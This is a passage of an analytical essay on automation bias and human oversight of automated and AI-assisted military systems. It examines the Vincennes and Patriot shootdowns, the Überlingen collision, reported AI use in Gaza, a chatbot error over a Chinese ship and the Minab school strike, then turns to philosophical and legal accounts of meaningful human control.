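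The crew of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Some of them recognised it as a commercial flight, and the ship's captain judged it no threat. However, his ship was not in the gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading towards it.

The Vincennes crew had trained for missile and small-boat attacks, and one exercise had them pick out attacking aircraft from ordinary air traffic. Because the ship deployed early, they missed two exercises that crews bound for the Gulf normally completed. They had never been in combat. Training had also taught them to rely on one another. Crowe defended this as unavoidable, arguing that no commander can double-check every report in a battle.

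The senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it was decisive. The question cannot be resolved from the tapes, because they do not show what Rogers and his senior advisers had called up on their own displays.

### Training for stress

Crist recommended that the Navy consider a programme to measure how stress affects people in a warship's combat centre and to include overload in battle simulations. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its psychologists developed stress exposure training, in which trainees learn what stress does to their thinking, practise ways of coping, and then do the task under increasing pressure. A 1996 meta-analysis of 37 studies of a closely related method, stress inoculation training, found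 that it reduced anxiety and, to a lesser extent, improved performance.

Other researchers in the programme worked on the errors that the inquiry had found. They taught teams to volunteer important information and leaders to give short, regular summaries of the situation. Officers learned to look for evidence against their current explanation and to notice when they had to keep making excuses for it. An officer with this training who believed that an F-14 was attacking would have had to explain why the aircraft was climbing. In simulated air-defence scenarios, officers who took the course considered more of the conflicting evidence. The Vincennes's computers had measured accurately, so this training was closer to what the crew needed than a general warning about computers.

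Even calmer officers would still have had to find the aircraft's altitude, and Kahn and colleagues note that studies from the stress programme also pointed to the design of the Aegis interface. Crowe had already recommended that engineers consider displaying "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen and separate crucial information from the rest. A 1992 thesis, whose abstract The Black Vault reproduces, criticised studies of the accident for concentrating on stress and examined organisation and context instead.

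### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot and Aegis because they have similar capabilities. Both can leave identification to people, identify tracks automatically or fire without human action while an operator watches. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, even when Aegis was running automatically. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army favoured the machine and the Navy favoured human judgement, but neither approach prevented disaster.

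An organisation chooses the default mode, the number of people at the consoles and what they can find out from other units. Training affects what operators do within these limits. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have waited longer if they had practised with false alarms, but training could not have replaced their missing communications equipment. In the F/A-18 case, an operator could have doubted the missile track and still launched missiles by obeying an order to get ready. The Army could have prevented that more reliably by changing the mode than by teaching scepticism.

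The Vincennes accident also had organisational causes. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer next to him, which left an inexperienced officer coordinating the air picture. Crist thought in hindsight that this had removed a check on the reports. The senior officer also had to relay information to headquarters by radio, and the internal voice channel was so crowded that it was hard to get a message across. Fogarty recommended strengthening the coordinator's position and giving the radio job to someone else, neither of which requires anyone to become more sceptical.

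The comparison is weaker as evidence about training. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 manual to show that the Navy taught sailors to doubt Aegis, but a manual from that year does not show what the Vincennes crew had learned by 1988. The manual warns that identification equipment may malfunction, but also says that sailors must assume an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and it does not give the correct reply. A sailor who follows this advice is more likely to shoot down an airliner, despite distrusting the equipment. The manual also says that actions should become "almost second nature", which sounds much like the drills that Hawley criticised.

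Kahn and colleagues attribute Patriot crews' trust partly to the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War. But a Patriot battery in that war failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. *Machine Failing* explains that the computer's timing had become inaccurate during long continuous operation, and that specialists had already written a fix but had not prioritised it. Crews could have learned from Dhahran that Patriot was fallible, or that letting a missile through was the worst thing that could happen.

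The two services also had different missions and crew sizes, and their accidents happened 15 years apart, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference came from training. A simulator experiment could vary the default mode and the training separately, with the same mix of airliners, friendly aircraft and attackers in every condition.

### Überlingen and the rule against overriding

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling two workstations while his colleague rested. Technicians had taken part of his warning system and his main telephone lines out of service. According to the German investigators' 2004 report, he noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the aircraft collided.

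Both aircraft carried the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects other aircraft by radio and tells pilots to climb or descend. Seven seconds after the controller's instruction, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the command to climb, but another pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the TCAS commands, repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, many of them children.

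The Tupolev's crew rejected correct advice from TCAS, but they had some justification. They had studied the system in theory without practising conflicts in a simulator. Their operating manual treated the controller's instructions as the more important protection and TCAS as an extra. International rules were also incomplete and partly contradictory. The investigators therefore blamed both the decisions made that night and the way the aviation industry had introduced TCAS.

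In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if a controller contradicts it, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the command. They may depart from the command if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall or of approaching ground take priority.

The main reason for the rule is that the two aircraft have to do different things.

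| | Boeing descends | Boeing climbs |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev climbs | The aircraft separate | They may collide |
| Tupolev descends | They may collide | The aircraft separate |

Whether it is safe to climb or descend depends on what the other aircraft does. The TCAS units on the two aircraft communicate and choose opposite commands, so both crews are safe if they obey. A pilot who makes a sensible choice of her own can still cause a collision, because the other pilot is following a TCAS command. At Überlingen, the controller's instruction would probably have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level.

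The rule is sound for several other reasons. TCAS does one narrow job, and its information about nearby aircraft is more current than a controller's radar picture. Pilots have only seconds, too little time to investigate a disagreement. Obeying an unnecessary command usually means only a brief climb or descent, whereas disobeying a correct one can kill everyone on both aircraft. In the earlier formula, rejecting right advice therefore does far more harm than rejecting wrong advice prevents. TCAS can still be wrong. At Überlingen it kept commanding the Boeing to descend although the Tupolev was descending too, and engineers later improved its ability to reverse a command when one crew does not comply.

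A similar rule requiring crews to obey "hostile" labels would be dangerous, because obeying a false label kills people. An enemy who knew about the rule could also try to trick the software into labelling friendly aircraft as hostile. A rule that forbids firing is easier to justify. For example, the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, and an army could forbid crews from firing into them without approval from a higher authority. But an enemy who discovered the corridors might use them too.

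Aircraft manufacturers can design controls that pilots cannot override. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes how Airbus sets hard limits that prevent manoeuvres that could damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Boeing traditionally warns pilots but lets them exceed the limits. Both companies' aircraft have good safety records, but both approaches have failed. In 2009 the autopilot of an Air France Airbus switched off after ice disrupted its speed measurements, and the crew stalled the aircraft without recognising the stall. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after new software had pushed their noses down. Pilots could override the software, but Boeing had not properly told them about it.

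### Hindsight and missing denominators

Anyone reading about the Vincennes today knows that the aircraft was an airliner, so its climb and its civilian code stand out. Rogers had to pick them out from a dozen other signals, most of which seemed to indicate an attack. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people a description of a 19th-century war and telling different groups different endings. People rated the ending they had been told as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

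The bias also affects which lessons organisations learn. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark, which had not fired at it, and killed 37 sailors. The United States then revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. In July 1988 the Vincennes shot down an airliner that was not attacking. After each incident the right decision seemed obvious, but a captain who had learned only from the Stark would have been more likely to shoot down the airliner.

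Investigators can partly correct for hindsight by asking what someone could have known at each moment, as Fogarty's team did with the tapes. They can also look at people who faced the same situation and chose differently, such as the captain of the Sides. Recordings matter because memory is unreliable. Several members of the Vincennes crew remembered a descent that never happened, and without the tapes the inquiry might have believed them because their accounts agreed.

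Even a perfect reconstruction of an accident would not show how often operators fail. The two Patriot shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 coalition sorties. They also make up two of the 11 known firings, or 18%, at objects Patriot had classified as missiles; the other nine firings were at real missiles. The rate therefore depends on whether shootdowns are counted per sortie or per firing. With only two events, chance alone also makes any rate very uncertain. The average number of shootdowns across many similar wars could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7.

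A trainer cannot tell from either figure how often operators follow wrong advice. Patriot crews fired in response to two false labels in the war, which is a failure rate of 100% if the system gave only those two, but 1% if it gave 200 and the crews held fire on the other 198. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, but its public summary does not give the number of false labels. To find the rate, an army would have to record and investigate the false labels that its crews rejected, as well as those that led to deaths.

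## Press reports from the wars in Gaza and Iran

Investigators of the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns could examine recordings and question the crews. What the public knows about the AI systems that Israel and the United States have used in Gaza and Iran comes mostly from journalism. Some of the reporting appeared within weeks and is very detailed, but most of the sources are unnamed people describing secret records. Readers cannot tell how much a source saw, or whether the source had a reason to blame the software, the staffing cuts or someone else's data.

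Ten articles about an event may also all rely on one report. Nearly everything published about a Chinese ship that American forces almost boarded comes from one CNN story with four sources. Many accounts of the strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab repeat one Bloomberg investigation.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army had used software called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources were six unnamed intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, repeats the magazine's claims that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for the system early in the war and that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

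The Israeli military replied that it did not use AI to identify terrorists. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. This does not directly contradict the officers, because analysts could have spent 20 seconds on a target despite the rule.

In a footnote to their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues write that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds, such as the 20-second figure, were "likely incorrect", citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. They think the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target its commanders required before a strike. If software rates how likely each person is to be a militant, a commander can get more targets by accepting lower ratings, but more of them will be mistakes. The footnote also relies on journalism,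 so it weakens the first account without disproving it. Both accounts could be partly true, since accepting lower ratings gives analysts more names to review, which could leave less time for each.

The two explanations have different implications for training. If commanders knew that about one name in ten was wrong and decided to strike anyway, an officer who approved the names was following their policy, however bad, and a course on automation bias would not have changed that policy.

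Even on +972's account, the officers' attitude to the machine may have mattered less than what they checked. Confirming that a target is a man catches an error only when the software has marked a woman. If the software has confused a man with a militant of the same name, he passes the check however suspicious the officer is. To catch that mistake, the officer would need other evidence about the man, time to read it and the authority to remove him from the list. Training could help officers weigh the evidence, but the army would first have to provide it, along with the time and authority to act on it.

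If the 10% rate applied to all 37,000 people, the software wrongly marked about 3,700. But the rate reportedly came from a sample of several hundred names that officers checked by hand, so it measures how often the software's results differed from the army's own judgement of who belonged to Hamas. It does not show how many of the people killed were civilians, or how many wrong names the analysts removed.

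### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported the ship incident for CNN on 18 September. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report had circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military was preparing to board the ship, with armed personnel getting ready and aircraft already in the air, when officials discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

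Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account step by step, beginning with an analyst at Special Operations Command who asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest.

| What happened | Who could have objected | What hid the need to object |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo | The analyst | The answer drew on genuine intelligence and may have seemed plausible |
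| The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard report format | The analyst, or an editor if there was one | The task was now about presentation, and the finding looked settled |
| The report circulated across the military | Anyone who received it | It looked like the reports that officials were used to trusting |
| Forces prepared to board the ship | Commanders and planners | The alleged cargo was alarming, and each office could assume that another had checked |
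| Officials examined the report shortly before the boarding | The officials, who stopped the operation | They looked past the format and found that a chatbot had identified the cargo |

Some of the entries about what hid the problem are inferences, because the public record has large gaps. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that nobody has said what checks the report went through or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had made a mistake.

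The analyst had the best chance to catch the error, because they could compare the chatbot's answer with the manifest. Training could have made that comparison a habit. But manifests can list obscure chemicals or part numbers, and the analyst may have asked the chatbot because the entry was unfamiliar. In that case, they would have needed an expert on nuclear components, because general scepticism about AI would not have enabled them to identify the material.

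Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias, but that description could fit only the analyst. The officials who received the report did not know that a machine had identified the cargo. They trusted a colleague's report, much as the officer on the Vincennes trusted his colleagues' reports about the airliner's height. A course on the dangers of chatbots would not have alerted them, because they did not know they were relying on one. A line in the report stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and that no one had confirmed the identification, would have taken almost no effort to add and would have shown them what to check.

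The second use of AI probably did much of the damage for this reason. An intelligence report should state where each claim came from and how certain it is. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers left out these details long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from.

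One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". A person stopped the operation, but none of the published accounts explains what prompted the closer look. If a routine review before every boarding caught the mistake, the military had a safeguard that worked, though late. If someone just happened to ask an extra question, the next false report might get through. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* repeats CNN's report that comparable errors had happened before, but gives no number.

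Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. The West Point study cannot show whether younger analysts are more trusting, because it compared cadets with civilians of the same age, not with older officers. The officials also said there was no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before an operation. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million personnel had used the military's GenAI.mil service and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. If one prompt in a million led to a serious mistake, there would be at least 20 such mistakes. Most would presumably have nothing to do with armed operations, but the military cannot rely on noticing each one while aircraft are in the air.

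### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps.

The evidence that outdated information led to the strike is fairly strong. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report from 11 March on the preliminary findings of the US military's investigation. According to those findings, officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the target coordinates with old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Later reports, based on accounts from officials involved in the investigation, support this. The US government has still not publicly accepted responsibility.

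The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) describes how much time the military had to correct its record of the site. Commercial satellite images suggest that a wall separated the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

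The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* mentions an earlier New York Times finding that the targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. The dates do not quite fit, since an image from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. Either the staff's images were older than that, or the changes were visible and nobody recognised them. This matters for training because a well-trained imagery specialist could have spotted a playground only if it existed when the images were taken.

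#### What Maven did

The role of the Maven Smart System is much less certain. This software, from the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff choose and coordinate targets. According to the Los Angeles Times, the site was already misclassified when it was entered into Maven with other potential targets, and it "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target for the first day. That wording leaves open whether the software ranked the school highly or planners picked it from a list the software displayed. Air Force Times cites a Washington Post report that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, but the school's may not have been among them. The New York Times report attributes the school's coordinates to Centcom officers.

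In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported in March that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed human error for the strike. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told reporters that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven's AI. Both accounts can be true, since people failed to update the database and others may then have failed to check it because they thought the software would.

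The officials said some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. If the officials are right, the staff made an unusual kind of omission error, because they were reassured by the absence of a warning that the system was not designed to give.

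Of the three cases, this is the one where training could most clearly have helped. An instructor could have told Maven's users that it did not check the age of its data, then given them an exercise with an outdated target. The Berlin students who had practised with missed alarms searched harder for faults when no alarm was showing, and Centcom staff might have done the same after similar practice. They would still have needed recent images, access to the 2019 note and enough time to look. If they had been trained to check the record but had checked it against the same database, they would only have confirmed the mistake.

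An outdated database can cause such a disaster without any AI. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after US databases failed to record the embassy's move to a new address. So the Minab strike does not by itself show that Maven made American targeting less accurate. Testing that would require comparing the share of wrong targets before and after the military adopted Maven, and no such figures are public.

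#### Inquiries and changes

The Pentagon began its full investigation in March 2026, and officials say it has been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intend to delay the report's release until after the elections at the earliest. In mid-October the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions that would force the Pentagon to hand over the report.

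Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* describes an 18-page report in which a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in the town of Lamerd. According to the Los Angeles Times, the mission also concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. This finding does not establish what Maven displayed or who looked at it.

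Palantir has since changed the software. One person familiar with the matter told reporters that Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the new check had already caught some anomalies. Some staff had wrongly assumed that Maven already did roughly this. The check could also make staff more confident in any target it does not flag, so they need to know how many outdated records it misses. Nobody has published that number. It is also unclear whether the check can read notes in separate systems, such as the 2019 note.

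### How speed and volume limit review

In laboratory experiments, a time limit puts pressure on one person making one decision. The pace of the Iran campaign also affected how many people looked at a target. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

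The software also reduces the number of people needed. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which about 20 people using Maven achieved results comparable to those of a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 support staff. Each person who handled a file had some chance of noticing a problem, even though most of the 2,000 were probably not checking whether a target was really a school. A process with one hundredth of the staff loses most of those chances unless someone deliberately replaces them.

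The Pentagon cut one group that might have done so, its civilian harm mitigation teams, which study who lives and works near a target and suggest ways to attack it with less danger to civilians. The Los Angeles Times reports that Hegseth's cuts reduced these teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team from ten people to one. No team member reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. The officials said it was unclear whether a reviewer would have raised questions about the school.

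If a reviewer needs 30 minutes to compare a target's file with a recent satellite image, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. Ten people working ten hours a day could finish in five days, while one person would need 50. If the cuts left only one reviewer, making that person more sceptical or better at reading images would hardly change the number of targets that nobody reviewed.

The strike could have waited five days, because a building that has been in a database for years does not have to be attacked within minutes of its selection. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado hurried because they thought they were under attack, whereas the Minab strike was hurried because the plan for the first day was to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That is a real military reason for speed, but it applies more to mobile missile launchers than to a fixed building. Removing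 a genuine base from the first day's list by mistake would have delayed an attack on it, while the failure to remove the school killed more than 150 people. An army could therefore let staff pause strikes on fixed sites freely and reserve its fastest procedure for targets that might escape.

If Maven saves hours on each target list, a commander can spend some of those hours checking the targets. According to the officials' account, however, the order to strike so many targets so quickly left less time to finalise them. Witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

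Lawmakers have asked the Pentagon whether a human verified the accuracy of the Minab target. They would learn little from a yes, because an officer might only have opened the file, seen "Revolutionary Guard facility" and confirmed that the coordinates matched. It would be more useful to ask what the officer compared the file with, how old that information was, how many other targets they had to review that day and whether they could have taken the school off the list.

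The military may also lack people who know how to make such a comparison. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the original Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he also described targeting as a moribund career field. He said it had declined during two decades in which the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. If he is right, the shortage began before Maven became central to American operations, and the training that might have helped at Minab was mainly in targeting itself, including how to tell when a site has changed and when to demand a new image.

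## Philosophical and legal accounts of meaningful human control

An officer can approve a target after glancing at a file or after spending an hour comparing the file with recent images. Campaigners and philosophers use the phrase "meaningful human control" to distinguish the second kind of approval from the first. Several governments have written related requirements into law or military policy.

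### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers, agreed that year to hold expert meetings on the subject. In a 2016 paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that someone who presses "fire" when a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation, does not exercise human control in any substantive sense, and the word "meaningful" was meant to exclude such cases.

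The US government prefers the term "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its delegation argued in 2016 that an operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise little judgement if she approved strikes by reflex. The campaign group Article 36 used almost the same example to defend "meaningful human control". But Article 36 wanted control over individual attacks, whereas the American wording lets a commander exercise judgement earlier, for instance when deciding to switch on a missile defence system.

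*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) defends the American approach and argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 fighter pilots, who are told by the Navy to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, though they are still responsible for the aircraft. The computer sets the angle better, and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

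### Two conditions for control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what such control consists of. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this to whole systems of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions:

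- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** someone in the chain of design and operation understands what the system can do and what effects it may have, and recognises that others can rightly hold them responsible for it.

Suppose the soldier at the air-defence console has ten seconds to approve a "hostile" label, and the software does not use transponder signals. One way to test tracking is to compare two aircraft that differ only in that the first is sending a civilian signal, which ought to affect the decision to fire. The software gives both the same label, so the system can respond to the difference only through the soldier. The system tracks the reason for sparing airliners if she would look at the signal and hold fire on the first aircraft, but not if she would approve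 both labels, even though a human approved each shot. Ten seconds may be enough for her to check the signal if it is next to the label, but not if she has to open another screen and work out which aircraft it came from.

In practice she will look only some of the time. A soldier who corrects 60% of wrong labels makes the system track that reason for 30 out of 50 airliners. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not set a threshold at which control becomes meaningful, so an army can use their account to identify a complete failure but not to decide whether 60% is enough.

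The log will contain the soldier's name, but the tracing condition also requires understanding. If nobody told her that the software ignores transponder signals, responsibility has to trace back to someone else. A commander who knew about this gap, knew that operators had ten seconds, and put the system into service anyway would meet the condition. If nobody in the chain understood the gap, the condition is not met, even if many people signed off.

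This account does not require that the operator be able to override the system. Pilots must obey TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, but TCAS responds to the reason that matters (keeping aircraft apart), and regulators who understand it are answerable for requiring pilots to obey it. By this account, an aircraft under TCAS could be under better control than an air-defence battery whose operator approves every shot by reflex.

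It is hard to decide whose reasons are relevant. A commander may accept many wrongly marked targets to strike more people. His system then responds very well to his reasons but badly to those behind the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that only relevant moral reasons count, but arguments about a weapon are often about which reasons those are.

### A right to override and the ability to use it

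In a decision at work, human autonomy is the capacity to form one's own judgement and act on it. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski and colleagues cite the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who distinguished several senses of the word: a capacity for self-government, the condition of actually governing oneself, an ideal, and a kind of personal sovereignty that rights protect. A formal right to override gives a soldier only the last of these. She may be entitled to hold fire, but if she has not seen a transponder signal, or cannot interpret it, she has no judgement of her own to act on.

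Institutions can also discourage people from using their right to challenge AI advice, and a course on automation bias would not change those incentives. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but still preferred to use them because the tools reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Doctors who prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, may acquire a reputation as overprescribers and could lose their licences.

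Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In weak automation bias, an operator follows the machine without consulting evidence available to her, which they regard as negligence. In strong automation bias, she has seen evidence against the advice but follows it anyway because she gives the machine's judgement more authority than her own. They give three arguments that strong automation bias threatens autonomy. First, the operator may be acting on a belief that she could easily recognise as inconsistent with another she holds. Second, she may lose some of her capacity to revise her beliefs. Third, a workplace that cultivates too much trust in machines may leave people less able to see themselves as legitimate decision-makers. They acknowledge that the first two arguments are weaker because they cover only some cases or hold only under certain conditions.

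People who doubt their own judgement may be right to defer to an AI. In one experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates of the share of tumour cells in a sample with AI assistance. In 67 cases they replaced their own estimate with the AI's, which improved 29 estimates and spoiled 38 that had been correct. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias and argue that low self-confidence is no excuse. But the experts also deferred in the other 29 cases and could not have known at the time which were which, so calling only the failures biased makes bias partly a matter of luck.

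Their example of a loan officer is more convincing. He thinks an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, though he isn't confident. An AI system rates her as high-risk. He knows its training data included too few gig workers, yet he follows it because it has usually been right. He has a specific reason to doubt it in this case, so he falls short of calibrated reliance whether or not the applicant repays.

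Another experiment they cite suggests that the label "AI" alone can make advice more persuasive. Participants judged how likely their partner in a game was to cooperate. Of those who thought it very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when an AI recommended doing so. The same kind of advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

To reduce such deference, Jovchevski and colleagues propose "reflection machines", which question the user's reasoning, and "defeaters", which present grounds for doubting a recommendation. Both resemble forcing functions and devil's advocates, which in experiments often led people to reject good advice as well as bad.

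### The moral crumple zone

Jovchevski and colleagues call an operator biased only when someone with the right expertise could have recognised the contradictory evidence. They blame how the organisation used the system if the operator had no time to check. They apply this reasoning to the Israeli analysts who reportedly approved targets in seconds.

Courts, employers and newspapers often hold a human operator responsible for an accident even when the operator had little control over the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

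One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel had gone out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was closed. It meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many early accounts blamed the operators, who had made mistakes but had also relied on a misleading light for crucial information.

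In a more recent example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while driving itself in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of drivers. Elish's idea draws attention to how much of the blame falls on the operator in such cases, even when, as here, the operator was at fault.

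Training can make it much easier to blame operators for missing errors while only slightly improving their chances of catching them. An army might give a soldier a one-hour lesson on automation bias and then ten seconds to assess each target. If she approves a strike on an airliner, the army can point to her training record, even though the lesson may have helped her only slightly.

### Oversight that protects a bad system

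Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and makes two objections. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can answer complaints by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. Vendors and agencies then benefit from the algorithm while front-line staff are held responsible for its errors.

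Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence.

Green's first objection is too broad if it means that people never correct algorithms. Hotline workers in Allegheny County picked out many families whose risk scores were too low. But most of the bail judges made worse decisions by overriding their algorithm, and no one could have predicted either result from a policy that a human would decide. The results support his demand for evidence about each use, though they weaken his general claim.

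Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), point out that laws put people into automated decisions for many reasons besides catching errors. A person may be there to treat someone with dignity, to slow a process down or to answer for the result. Someone refused a benefit may reasonably want a human to listen to her, even if that human is no more accurate than the algorithm. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to state which job the human has and to regulate the human and the machine together. This is a good argument against dropping human involvement whenever it fails to raise accuracy, but it does not help an army that keeps a soldier at the console specifically to catch mistakes.

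Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers are fallible and draws on the design of democratic institutions, which already allows for office-holders who may be incompetent or badly motivated. His remedies include collective decisions, limited terms and outside review, which are better suited to a benefits office than to a military unit under attack.

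Green's proposal can itself do harm, because gathering good evidence takes time and people who make decisions unaided also make mistakes. If a tool would raise accuracy even with mediocre oversight, spending a year proving the quality of the oversight delays that improvement. A trial with a limited number of cases could reduce the harm, though an agency could not easily run one with weapons.

### American and British military rules

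The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires the military services to train operators and commanders to understand how a weapon's autonomy works and what its limits are in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes, and to certify that operators have been trained. Weapons must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating their functions and must pass realistic tests. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

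None of this creates a general right of veto, because the directive permits fully autonomous weapons as well as semi-autonomous and supervised ones. It also covers only weapons, not all the software that contributes to an attack. A programme that recommends targets to planners is a decision-support system, not a weapon, even if the planners approve everything it suggests.

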